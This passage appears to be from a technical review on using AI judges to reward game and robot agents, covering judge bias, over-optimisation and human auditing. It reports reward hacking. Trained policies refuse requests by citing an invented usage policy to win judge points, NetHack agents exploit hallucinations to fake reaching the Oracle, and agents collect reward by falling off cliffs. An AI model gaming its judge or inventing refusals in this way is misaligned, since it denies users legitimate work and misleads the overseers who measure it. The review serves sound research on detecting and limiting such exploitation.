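In the researchers' own remedy, the model is first given only the task and the opening screen, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then uses that description to judge the whole recording. For a waterfall, the description might include flowing water and a clear view from a distance. On the website tasks, this raised failure detection from 47% to 71% but lowered recall from 90% to 84%. At a 10% success rate, the share of passes that were wrong would fall from 84% to 76%, still far too high for training.

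Other judges are too strict. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on AI-generated robot videos, reports that GPT-5 caught 90% of failures in a test on 100 real robot clips but passed only 66% of successes. Wang and colleagues examined the phone recordings that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. There were 48 such recordings with GPT-5-mini, of which 30 were successes judged as failures, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, of which 71 were failures judged as successes. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular judge is too strict or too lenient.

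Combining judges lets a developer choose how strict to be. When Wang and colleagues passed an attempt if at least three of six GPT-5-mini methods voted for it, precision was 90% and recall 93%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95% but cut recall to 67%. The stricter rule would discard a third of the successes, which is a problem early in training, when successes are rare.

An AI judge can also be more lenient toward worse work. For *WMEval* (2026), a test of AI-generated game-like worlds, three people and a vision-language model scored 126 videos. The model ranked the generators almost exactly as the people did, but its scores covered a much narrower range. For a reference world built in the Unity game engine, the model's average score was 0.92 and the people's was 0.90. For one of the weakest generators, the model's average was 0.78 and the people's was 0.52. An agent trained on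 scores like these would get little extra reward for improving from bad play to good.

An AI judge can score consistently and still be lenient. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a test of games built by coding agents, GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same average scores in ten repeated runs, but in a small comparison it was slightly more generous than people. The people were stricter about artwork and depth of content, which resemble the matters of taste in BASALT.

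### Order effects and missed detail

An AI judge that compares two recordings may favour the first or the second regardless of what they show. Researchers have found this position bias in AI judges of chatbot answers, but none of the tests above reports its size for recordings of agents.

Suppose a judge recognises the better recording in 70% of pairs and picks the first one in the rest. If the order is random, the judge is right 85% of the time. But if the developer always shows the old policy first, the new policy will lose every pair in which the judge can't identify the better recording, and real improvement will look smaller than it is. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals the problem, because in 30% of pairs it will pick a different recording when the order is reversed. The developer can count those pairs as ties. This doubles the judge's computation but requires no extra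 human ratings.

Judges can also miss things because they usually receive only a sample of the frames. The default judge of the phone recordings received 48 screenshots. Over the 12 minutes of BASALT's house task, 48 screenshots would be 15 seconds apart, and an agent could knock a hole in a neighbour's wall between two of them. Wang and colleagues found that the judge was 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate with 48 screenshots than with only the last one. But it was 3 to 4 points less accurate with 192 very small screenshots than with 48 larger ones that had the same total number of pixels. In a game, shrinking the frames could hide an open gate or the contents of an inventory.

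Adding video doesn't always help an AI judge. In BrowserArena, GPT-4o matched people's votes 79% of the time when it received only a text record of the agents' steps, 48% with only the screen recording, and 68% with both. On 25 tasks, the gap between 68% and 79% is about three tasks, so the evidence that adding the recording reduced agreement is weak. The text was clearly useful, though, and a game developer could supply a similar record by logging each block the agent places or breaks.

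The developer can also use a log to test whether the judge misses details. They can pick some recordings in which the agent broke a village wall and some in which it didn't, then ask the judge whether any wall was damaged. The log shows whether the agent broke a wall, so nobody has to watch the recordings to check the judge's answers.

### BEDD as a test set

*BEDD*, the dataset of crowdworkers' answers from BASALT 2022, could serve as a public test of AI judges on fuzzy tasks. Nobody seems to have published an AI judge's results on it. Zheng and colleagues discuss *BEDD* but collected new ratings for their own test.

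A developer could give the judge the crowdworkers' recordings and questions, then measure its agreement with the crowdworkers on each question. As a first check, the developer could recalculate the ranking from the judge's answers. A judge is not worth using if it doesn't put the two expert humans at the top and the random agent at the bottom.

The developer would still have to collect second ratings of some pairs to measure how well people agree. The data has been public since 2023, so a model may have been trained on the answers. The recordings also show agents from 2022, whose failures may be easier to recognise than those of current agents. The developer would have good reason to reject a judge that does poorly on *BEDD*, but would still need ratings of the current policy's play before trusting one that does well.

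One question in *BEDD* is which player seemed more human. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues had tried to automate that judgement in *Navigation Turing Test* (2021). People watched recordings of human players and AI agents navigating Bleeding Edge, the console game from the jump-pad experiments, and judged which looked more human. The researchers trained six kinds of classifier to tell human play from agents' play, then compared the results with people's judgements. The best classifiers separated humans from agents well, but predicting people's finer judgements of how human-like each agent was remained unsolved. A developer improving an agent mostly needs those finer judgements, because each new version has to be compared with the previous one.

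## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the judge

A test against human ratings measures how accurately a judge scores existing play, but training changes how the agent plays. The agent repeats whatever the judge scores highly, so a type of play that the judge overrates can come to dominate the agent's behaviour even if it was too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose one waterfall attempt in 1,000 ends with a picture of a snowy cliff, which the judge always mistakes for falling water. The judge is right about all other attempts and passes 20% of them. A test of the judge on 300 random recordings has a 74% chance of including no snowy cliff. The developers then train the agent to imitate the attempts that passed, let it play again, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of a snowy cliff by five, because those attempts pass five times as often as the rest. If the agent gets no better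 at real waterfalls, snowy cliffs make up 76% of its attempts after five rounds. The judge's pass rate has risen from 20% to 81%, while the real success rate has fallen from 20% to 5%.

### Rising scores and falling performance

This pattern is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

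The horizontal axis of their curve is the distance d that the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which averages, over the new policy's own choices, the logarithm of how much more probable each choice has become. An agent that now always makes a choice it used to make 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality was close to

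R = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. True quality peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, and the whole gain has gone by 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, it peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8, and returns to its starting level at d = 12.2.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so exploitation set in more slowly. More labels also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the number of labels, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many to buy. It also notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained policies directly on comparisons. Leaving out the reward model, as PLARE does with Gemini's preferences, is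 therefore unlikely to prevent over-optimisation.

Random errors alone would not make true quality fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. If there is only noise, and both quality and noise follow a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

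With equal variances, an attempt that scores two points above average is on average only one point better, so training still helps, but less than the scores suggest. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to policies starting to behave in ways for which the reward model's assumptions no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length well after extra words stop helping.

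### AI judges in training

Judges that perform similarly on a test can produce very different policies when used for training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, whose scores served as the standard of quality. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned in writing first. This training greatly narrowed the gap between the two types in how well they agreed with the larger model. But policies trained with the immediate judges got rising scores from those judges while their scores from the larger model eventually fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges continued to get high scores from the larger model.

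Those high scores were misleading too. The policies had learned to refuse the request, claim that it broke an invented usage policy, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The larger model gave these answers high scores even though the researchers had added a rule to its prompt against outputs designed to win points. When GPT-4.1 judged a public creative-writing test, it preferred one such policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A person would have seen the trick at once, but checking with a second AI judge would have confirmed the apparent improvement.

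In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how a judge's errors grew during training. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge marking each answer against a checklist. At intervals, a panel of three stronger models marked the same answers. In a test before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. Of the criteria that the judge newly started to credit during training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end.

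With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new medical credits, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. A better judge seems well worth its cost, although the panel also consisted of AI models and may have missed errors that all of them share.

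A game agent can't invent a usage policy if the judge only watches its play, but many current agents also write text. *VAGEN* (2025) trained vision-language models to describe what they saw and predict what would happen next, and used a language model to judge the descriptions. This improved their play overall, but some agents learned to write text that satisfied the judge without understanding the scene. Simple rules, such as rejecting a description that mentions no valid action, can catch the crudest cases.

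### Exploits in games

The NetHack agents trained on both the game's reward and Llama 2's preferences found a more elaborate trick for the task of reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues report that the agents almost never left the first level. An agent survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Monsters then looked like characters from other parts of the game. The agent stayed near one without attacking until it happened to look like the Oracle, and the game's check recorded a success.

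Agents trained only on the game's reward never found this trick. The agent learned to survive and kill monsters from the preference reward, and the game's reward led it to use those skills on the mold. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward on its own led to reasonable behaviour. An agent trained with a reworded prompt that had nearly the same meaning went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. Rewording is an unreliable remedy, since nobody could have predicted which wording would work. The flaw was in the hand-written check. When the researchers made it reject hallucinated Oracles, agents still learned the task but succeeded less often.

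In other games, the AI-generated reward was itself flawed. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, used CLIP and a similar model for video to give agents extra reward when their play matched written instructions. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected this reward for falling off cliffs. The models were poor at judging meaning and order, and still gave high scores when the researchers played a recording backwards, negated the instruction, or cut out half of a two-part task.

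The researchers also compared two kinds of error using an artificial reward that was otherwise perfect. Removing the reward from some subgoals did less harm than adding small false rewards at some places on the map. The comparison is rough, because 10% of the places on a map is a much larger number than 10% of the subgoals. The researchers also chose tasks with very rare rewards, which may exaggerate the effect of false rewards.

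Newer vision-language models make similar mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut and used the open model Qwen3-VL to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The reward rose steadily, but the arm never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often reported success when the arm had only picked up the object. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed to judge robots' progress, makes errors that people would easily catch. In one case, it gave two points out of five to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

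### Rewards for lucky guesses

A reward can encourage bad habits even when every rewarded success is real. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to gather evidence before answering. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it should lift another. If it guesses cup 4 instead, it will be right half the time, and a reward for correct answers gives a lucky guess full credit.

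Telling a language-model judge where the cylinder is doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent lists the cups that could still hold the cylinder, and the judge scores the share of its claims that are true. If the evidence leaves cups 2 and 4 equally likely, "Cups 2 and 4" scores ½, while "Cup 4" scores either 1 or 0 and also averages ½. The agent gains nothing by admitting its uncertainty, although only the first answer fits the evidence.

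The researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), uses the fact that the simulator knows the rules of the task. At every step it lists the hidden answers that fit what the agent has seen and calculates their probabilities. An ideal player, or teacher, uses these probabilities to decide whether to continue or answer. The agent's reward is then

reward = ln(probability that the teacher would take the same action)

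Lifting cup 2 or 4 earns about 0. Guessing cup 4 earns −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there, because the teacher would make that guess only about 0.06% of the time.

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes Minesweeper, Sokoban and the cups. They tested the models on new games from this set and on two benchmarks not used in training. Pro-Worlds consists of 15 visual puzzles in which the agent sees a large picture through a small window and can move the window up to 35 times. RoboQuest has ten robot tasks in simulated kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of model and test set, and the range across models for answers given before the evidence was sufficient.

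| Training | Average accuracy | Answers given too early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 76–87% |
| Reward for correct answers (GRPO) | 24.6% | 73–89% |
| Reward for correct answers, plus a judge of written beliefs (PPO) | 33.5% | 56–83% |
| RLVB | 42.7% | 44–46% |

The judge helped despite its fault. The nine-point gap between the last two rows is not entirely due to the judge, because it scored only the written beliefs, and the training algorithms also differed. On one of the models, RLVB took 74 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the method with a judge, which also made about 12,600 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The trained agents did better than the untrained ones because they gathered more evidence before answering. They were no more accurate when both answered from the same amount of evidence.

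RLVB needs a simulator that can list every possible hidden answer, so it can't be used for the scenic waterfall. It could suit search tasks in games, such as finding a key or working out which villager sells a map. The result on RoboQuest, where no such calculation was possible, suggests that the habit of gathering evidence can carry over. If a developer has to use a judge, it may help to hide the answer from the judge and ask whether the agent's observations justify its claim, but the experiment did not include such a judge.

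### What is specific to AI judges

Agents also exploit reward models trained on preference labels, even when no AI judge is involved. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run on each of their nine Atari games and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. Careless raters are not the main explanation, because a program with access to the true score supplied most of the labels in that study. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons is inaccurate in some situations, and an agent can find those situations over millions of training steps.

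A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels is open to two kinds of error. The reward model may mispredict the judge's answers, and the judge may disagree with people. New labels from any source correct the first kind of error, but new labels from the same judge reinforce the second. A person who sees a snowy cliff for the first time will mark it as a failure, whereas a vision-language model that has already passed it will pass it again. People also have shared blind spots, as when a robot hand seemed to grasp an object from the camera's angle, but they can change the camera once somebody notices.

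AI judges have other weaknesses that are less common in human judges. A developer can run an AI judge on every attempt, so an agent can train against it for weeks without anyone watching. The agent's own text can also influence the judge's verdict.

### Signs to watch during training

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting its judge is a rising judge score while an independent measure falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this in language models by testing the policy every 20 training steps on tasks outside the training set. Each answer is scored by both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge is only lenient by a fixed amount, the gap between the two scores stays constant, so fixed leniency can't explain one score rising while the other falls.

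For a game agent, the second measure could be a programmatic check or a sample of human ratings. Either would be safer than another AI judge. People need to rate only a little play at each checkpoint, but small samples reveal only large changes. With 100 recordings per checkpoint, a fall in the human-rated success rate from 50% to 35% is just large enough to distinguish from chance.

Changes in play are easier to monitor. The developer can log the length of each attempt, how many different places the agent visits, and how often it repeats the same actions. On HiddenGames, the untrained models took only two to three steps on average before answering, while those trained with RLVB took about eight. Shorter play isn't always worse, since a skilled agent also wastes less time, so somebody should watch a few of the attempts that changed most. Huang and colleagues also plotted where agents were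 when they received rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rewards were scattered across the whole map instead of concentrated near the goals, which exposed the fault without anyone watching hours of play.

A change in an agent's playing style is a reason to retest the judge, even when nobody suspects exploitation. Schmid and Frosio measured how well their Trackmania agent could recognise its own collisions with barriers. Its F1 score was 26% when it was told to avoid the middle of the road and 13% when it was told to stay there. The agent was not training on these estimates, so the difference came from the situations it drove into rather than from exploitation.

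Disagreement between judges is a useful warning of exploitation, particularly when it concerns attempts that have only recently started to pass. In the medical experiment, the panel's rejections of newly credited criteria rose long before training ended. Agreement is weaker evidence that no exploitation is happening, because several judges gave high scores to the fake refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

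### Limiting drift and stopping early

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

reward = judge's score − λ × KL divergence

A game agent usually starts from a clone of human players, so the penalty keeps it close to human play. In the snowy-cliff example, the agent chooses between the trick, which always passes, and an honest attempt, which passes 20% of the time. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the agent's original odds of choosing the trick by exp(0.8/λ). The agent would still use the trick 75% of the time with λ = 0.1, but only 5% of the time with λ = 0.2. However, the penalty would hold back a good technique just as strongly if it were equally rare in the original policy.

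Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty gave no better true quality at a given distance from the starting policy, and that its effect resembled stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues also saw no improvement from a penalty and left it out. RLVB instead limits how far the policy can move from where it was at the start of each training phase. This limit ended its runs after 20 to 35 of the planned 50 updates, but the reported results don't isolate the limit's effect.

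Stopping training early is simpler, if the developer can tell when to stop. The training judge's score doesn't show this, because it peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. For policies that are language models, the researchers propose a signal that needs no second judge. They add the checklist to the policy's prompt, generate answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the checklist. When this gap stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped learning to satisfy the checklist. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It might work for an agent built on a language model, such as SIMA 2, but not for a small network that only outputs button presses, because such a network can't take a written checklist as input.

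For other agents, the developer can save a checkpoint every few hours and have people compare recordings from several of them, since the best checkpoint may come well before the last.

### Refreshing the judge

Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model. In their normal runs, performance sometimes fell while predicted reward rose, but the next labels covered the new behaviour and corrected the error. Continued updating therefore has the best evidence of any remedy in games, though that evidence comes from short clips in which exploits were easy to see.

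Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that training a new reward model at k points along the same total distance d raises true quality by a further β × d × ln k. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, using two reward models instead of one adds 1.2, and using four adds 2.5. Each doubling of k adds the same amount but requires twice as many rounds of labelling. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test, and they expect it to fail for very large k.

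Because an AI judge's own new labels are not enough to correct it, the developer has to find recordings that people and the judge score differently, then change the judge's prompt, add the recordings as examples, or train the judge on them. If the judge still passes recordings that people reject, a person or a program has to take over that part of the judgement.

### Stricter rules for success

False positives are often the more harmful error, so developers can require stronger evidence before giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small vision-language model too often classed a robot's failed attempts as successes when it answered only yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. The test covered only 40 hand-labelled attempts, so it is unclear how large the reduction would be elsewhere.

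Huang and colleagues combined a strict threshold with lower rewards for suspiciously frequent successes. The agent is rewarded only once per instruction, and only if the match between its play and the instruction exceeds the threshold. The reward is 1 minus the share of time that the previous policy's play counted as a match. If the previous policy seemed to be climbing a ladder 60% of the time, the reward for climbing one falls to 0.4. The table shows results for one of their two reward models.

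| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Match with instructions | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Strict match | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Strict match and bonus for exploring | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The strict version helped a lot in Minigrid, a set of simple grid mazes. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, agents did better without any reward for following instructions. Adding this reward to an exploration bonus clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. A stricter rule limits the damage from a poor judge, but using no judge may still be better.

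Gumbsch and colleagues made the judge stricter by automatically rewriting its instructions. They took three successful demonstrations of a task and cut each into clips that started at the beginning and ended at different moments, so most showed unfinished work. A second vision-language model revised the instruction up to 100 times, and the system kept each revision that reduced errors, giving false positives by far the most weight. One revised instruction required a mug to be "fully under the coffee machine". On a task that involved picking up a can, false positives fell from 26.1% of unfinished clips to none, but the share of successes the judge recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

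These figures come from the same clips that guided the revisions, and none of those clips showed tricks that a trained agent had invented. The better evidence is that robots trained with the revised instructions succeeded more often, including a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The method should be easy to try in games, since most developers already have recordings of people completing the task.

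### Combining judges and repairing checklists

As with human raters, requiring two judges to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but that both made each type of error in nearly the same proportion. For example, both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. Combining different sources of evidence is therefore safer than combining different language models. A program that counts blocks of falling water would reject every snowy cliff, leaving the vision-language model to decide whether the view is attractive.

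Checklists also need safeguards. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy never trains twice on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts, and presents this as an addition to methods like *Rubric Dropout*. Both papers concern language models' answers, so it is uncertain whether their methods would help with game agents.

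A more accurate judge can't make up for criteria missing from the checklist. Even with the stronger judge in the medical and science experiments, AI judges with the checklist preferred the trained policy's answers, while those without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate and less concise. An agent building a village house could earn full marks for its walls, door and roof while blocking the neighbours' only path.

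## Dividing the work between people and AI judges

People and AI judges tend to make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people's and AI models' answers to questions about topics such as deception and unsafe plans. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for two AI models and 0.41 for a model and a group of people. People are therefore more likely than a second model to catch what the first model missed, but a developer can't afford to pay them to watch everything.

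If an agent plays 10,000 three-minute episodes, rating all of them would take 500 hours. The table gives rough estimates for five ways to use less human time or use it better.

| Arrangement | Human work | Hours | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the judge's instructions | Rate 300 recordings and adjust the prompt to fit | 15 | 3D games |
| Label the cases where the judge is unsure | Rate the least certain 15% | 75 | Simulated robot arms, fact-checking, safety questions |
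| Audit a random sample | Rate 200 episodes | 10 | Language models' answers |
| Give raters the judge's advice | Rate every episode with AI help | About 500 | Fact-checking, safety questions |
| Set the goal and inspect the behaviour | Watch 20 recordings in each of four rounds | 4 | A commercial racing game, simulated robots |

Calibrating a judge takes little work because the developer can reuse the instructions, as Google DeepMind did when Gemini scored SIMA 2's practice. A developer could also train the judge itself on people's labels, but a judge trained this way may not work well on new material. *FailBench* (2026) tested models that judge whether robots succeeded. Every model trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below all the general-purpose models except the smallest. Adjusting the instructions therefore seems safer than retraining for a judge that has to score several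 games.

### Setting the goal and inspecting the behaviour

The best test of a hybrid arrangement in a commercial game comes from Gran Turismo 7. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted an agent that won races, obeyed the rules and was a good sport. They described this in one sentence and then ran four rounds:

1. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions.
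2. A filter kept the five that best fitted the preferences from earlier rounds, and the researchers trained an agent on each.
3. GPT-4.1 compared every pair of agents, using video and a record of the car's movements, and a Bradley–Terry model ranked them.
4. One of the researchers watched the best agent and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used in the next round.

GPT-4.1 made 40 comparisons per run, while the person wrote only a few comments. The researchers repeated the whole process ten times. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. GT Sophy is Sony's superhuman racing agent, which experts trained with a hand-designed reward.

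| Arrangement | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, a person's comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, a person's comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments clearly mattered, but the benefit of having GPT-4.1 choose among several agents is less certain, because the gap between ten and eight valid agents could easily be chance. All the comments came from one researcher who knew the system well, and a game designer might need more rounds.

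Ten people who knew the game also compared some of the agents. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time, and they agreed with one another 79% of the time. GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 63% when it had only video and to 71% when it had only the record of the car's movements. A studio copying this arrangement should therefore give the judge game data as well as video. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict much better than chance and each run collected at most 40.

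The arrangement saves human time by using a lot of machine time. Fully training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each trial agent received a fifth of that training, so training 20 of them one after another would take about 40 days.

In *ICPL*, Yu and colleagues also had a language model revise the reward code, but in response to preferences between behaviours. On nine simulated robot tasks, with a program supplying the preferences, this cut the number of queries more than thirtyfold. It also worked with real people, who mostly preferred the resulting humanoid's jump to one produced without their feedback.

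Both methods need a goal that code can express once somebody has pointed out what is wrong. For example, "stop cutting corners" can become a penalty for leaving the track, but there is no similar rule for "make the picture more scenic."

### Labelling only the uncertain cases

For a task like that, people have to judge some of the play, and they can concentrate on the cases where the automatic labels seem least reliable. Choosing uncertain pairs gave mixed results when people supplied all the labels, but here the machine labels the rest.

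Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated robot arms in *Preference VLM*. Their method, PrefVLM, uses a small image-matching model like CLIP to score every frame of two clips, then labels the clip with the higher total as better. A reward model trained on these labels estimates how likely each one is to be right. PrefVLM keeps the likely labels, reverses the very unlikely ones, and sends a sample of the rest to a person. The person's answers also help retrain a few layers added to the image-matching model.

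On five tasks, PrefVLM needed 1,000 labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000. The researchers call these labels human feedback, but a program probably gave them, because the PEBBLE runs with 2,000 labels would have needed 50,000 answers in total. A human rater would make more mistakes than a program, especially on pairs chosen for being unclear.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to eight tasks and named it ROVED. It needed half as many labels on most tasks and 80% fewer on opening a drawer. When the researchers sent random pairs for labelling instead of uncertain ones, the agent did worse but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels. Some of the saving therefore comes from the machine labels rather than the choice of pairs.

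ROVED can also send the uncertain pairs to a large vision-language model. Gemini 1.5 Pro took about five seconds per answer, while the small model took less than 0.009 seconds. With half as many Gemini answers, ROVED performed at least as well as RL-VLM-F, which gets all its labels from Gemini. A developer could have the small model label most pairs, the large one label the uncertain pairs, and people label those that remain unclear.

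A study of fact-checking with real people provides better evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI model check each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. They measured the model's confidence as the share of runs that gave its most common answer. When that share was 62% or lower, they used the majority vote of several people instead.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
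|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the least certain | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were 11 points more accurate than the AI on 15% of the sentences, so having people judge those sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold based on how well it worked on this set.

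Uncertain cases may also take longer to rate. The raters completed about 25 ratings an hour on the full set, but only 14 in later experiments that used less certain sentences. Most of the later raters also had AI advice to read, which probably slowed them down. If difficulty explains the whole difference, 15% of the cases would take about 26% of the hours, and the 75 hours in the first table would become about 130.

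The method did not work reliably on the safety questions that Shi and colleagues used. People got 62.5% right and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either gave one would have scored 78.0%, so there was room for improvement. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone, even though the researchers had used the test results to pick the best selection rule for each combination.

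The models' confidence was not informative enough. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), whether selective rating is worthwhile when measuring a model's performance depends on how large the cheaper rater's errors are, how much the more expensive ratings vary, and how unevenly the cheaper rater's errors are spread. A game developer can check the last of these in a pilot by comparing the judge's error rates on its most and least confident verdicts. If the rates are similar, people might as well rate episodes chosen at random.

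### Auditing a random sample

A random audit measures how often an AI judge is wrong, including when its confidence is high. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 episodes and passes 60% of them. People then rate 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | People say success | People say failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 100 | 20 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 76 |

The 20 false positives are 10% of all the audited episodes, and the four false negatives are 2%. The judge therefore overstates the success rate by 8 percentage points, and the corrected rate is

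60% − (10% − 2%) = 52%

The 200 human ratings alone also give 52% (104 successes), but the corrected figure is more precise. If the sample had happened to contain more successes, people might have passed 57% of it and the judge 65%. The human ratings alone would then have given 57%, but the judge would still have overstated the rate by 8 points, and subtracting this from its 60% over the whole set would still have given 52%.

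This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (FP + FN − (FP − FN)²)/m

where p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of episodes that only the judge scored, m is the number audited, and FP and FN are the shares of false positives and false negatives. In the example,

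variance = 0.24/9,800 + (0.12 − 0.0064)/200 = 0.00059

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 2.4 percentage points. For the 200 human ratings alone, it is √(0.52 × 0.48/200), or 3.5 points. Reaching 2.4 points without the judge would take 0.52 × 0.48/0.00059, or about 420 human ratings. The ten-hour audit combined with the judge is therefore as precise as about 21 hours of human rating alone.

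The correction fixes the measured success rate but not the reward. In the audit, 20 of the judge's 120 passes were wrong, so about one in six rewarded attempts was a failure. To reduce that share, the developer has to improve the judge or replace some of its verdicts.

With a weaker judge, the correction can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and the judge is right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures. False positives are 9% of episodes and false negatives 1%. Auditing 200 episodes then gives an estimate about as precise as 190 human ratings would give without the judge, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by using the 200 human ratings alone.

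A weighted version avoids this:

success rate = human rate in the audit + λ × (judge's pass rate elsewhere − judge's pass rate in the audit)

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human ratings. Chen and colleagues derive the best value of λ from the judge's errors. For the weak judge, the best λ is 0.48, which makes the 200 ratings worth about 320. For the judge in the first example, it is 0.77, which makes the 200 ratings worth about 470 instead of 420.

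Even with a tuned weight, an AI judge adds little if its scores are only weakly correlated with people's. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this by comparing such judges with workers' ratings. With the full correction, estimates were up to 1.8 times as uncertain as those from human ratings alone. With a tuned weight, they were between 0.96 and 1.02 times as uncertain, so adding the judge made almost no difference.

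Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that few AI judges reduced the number of human labels needed. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and answerer. Only six pairs would have saved labels on a set of text questions, and none would have on a set with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as using no judge. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered about that share of the questions correctly.

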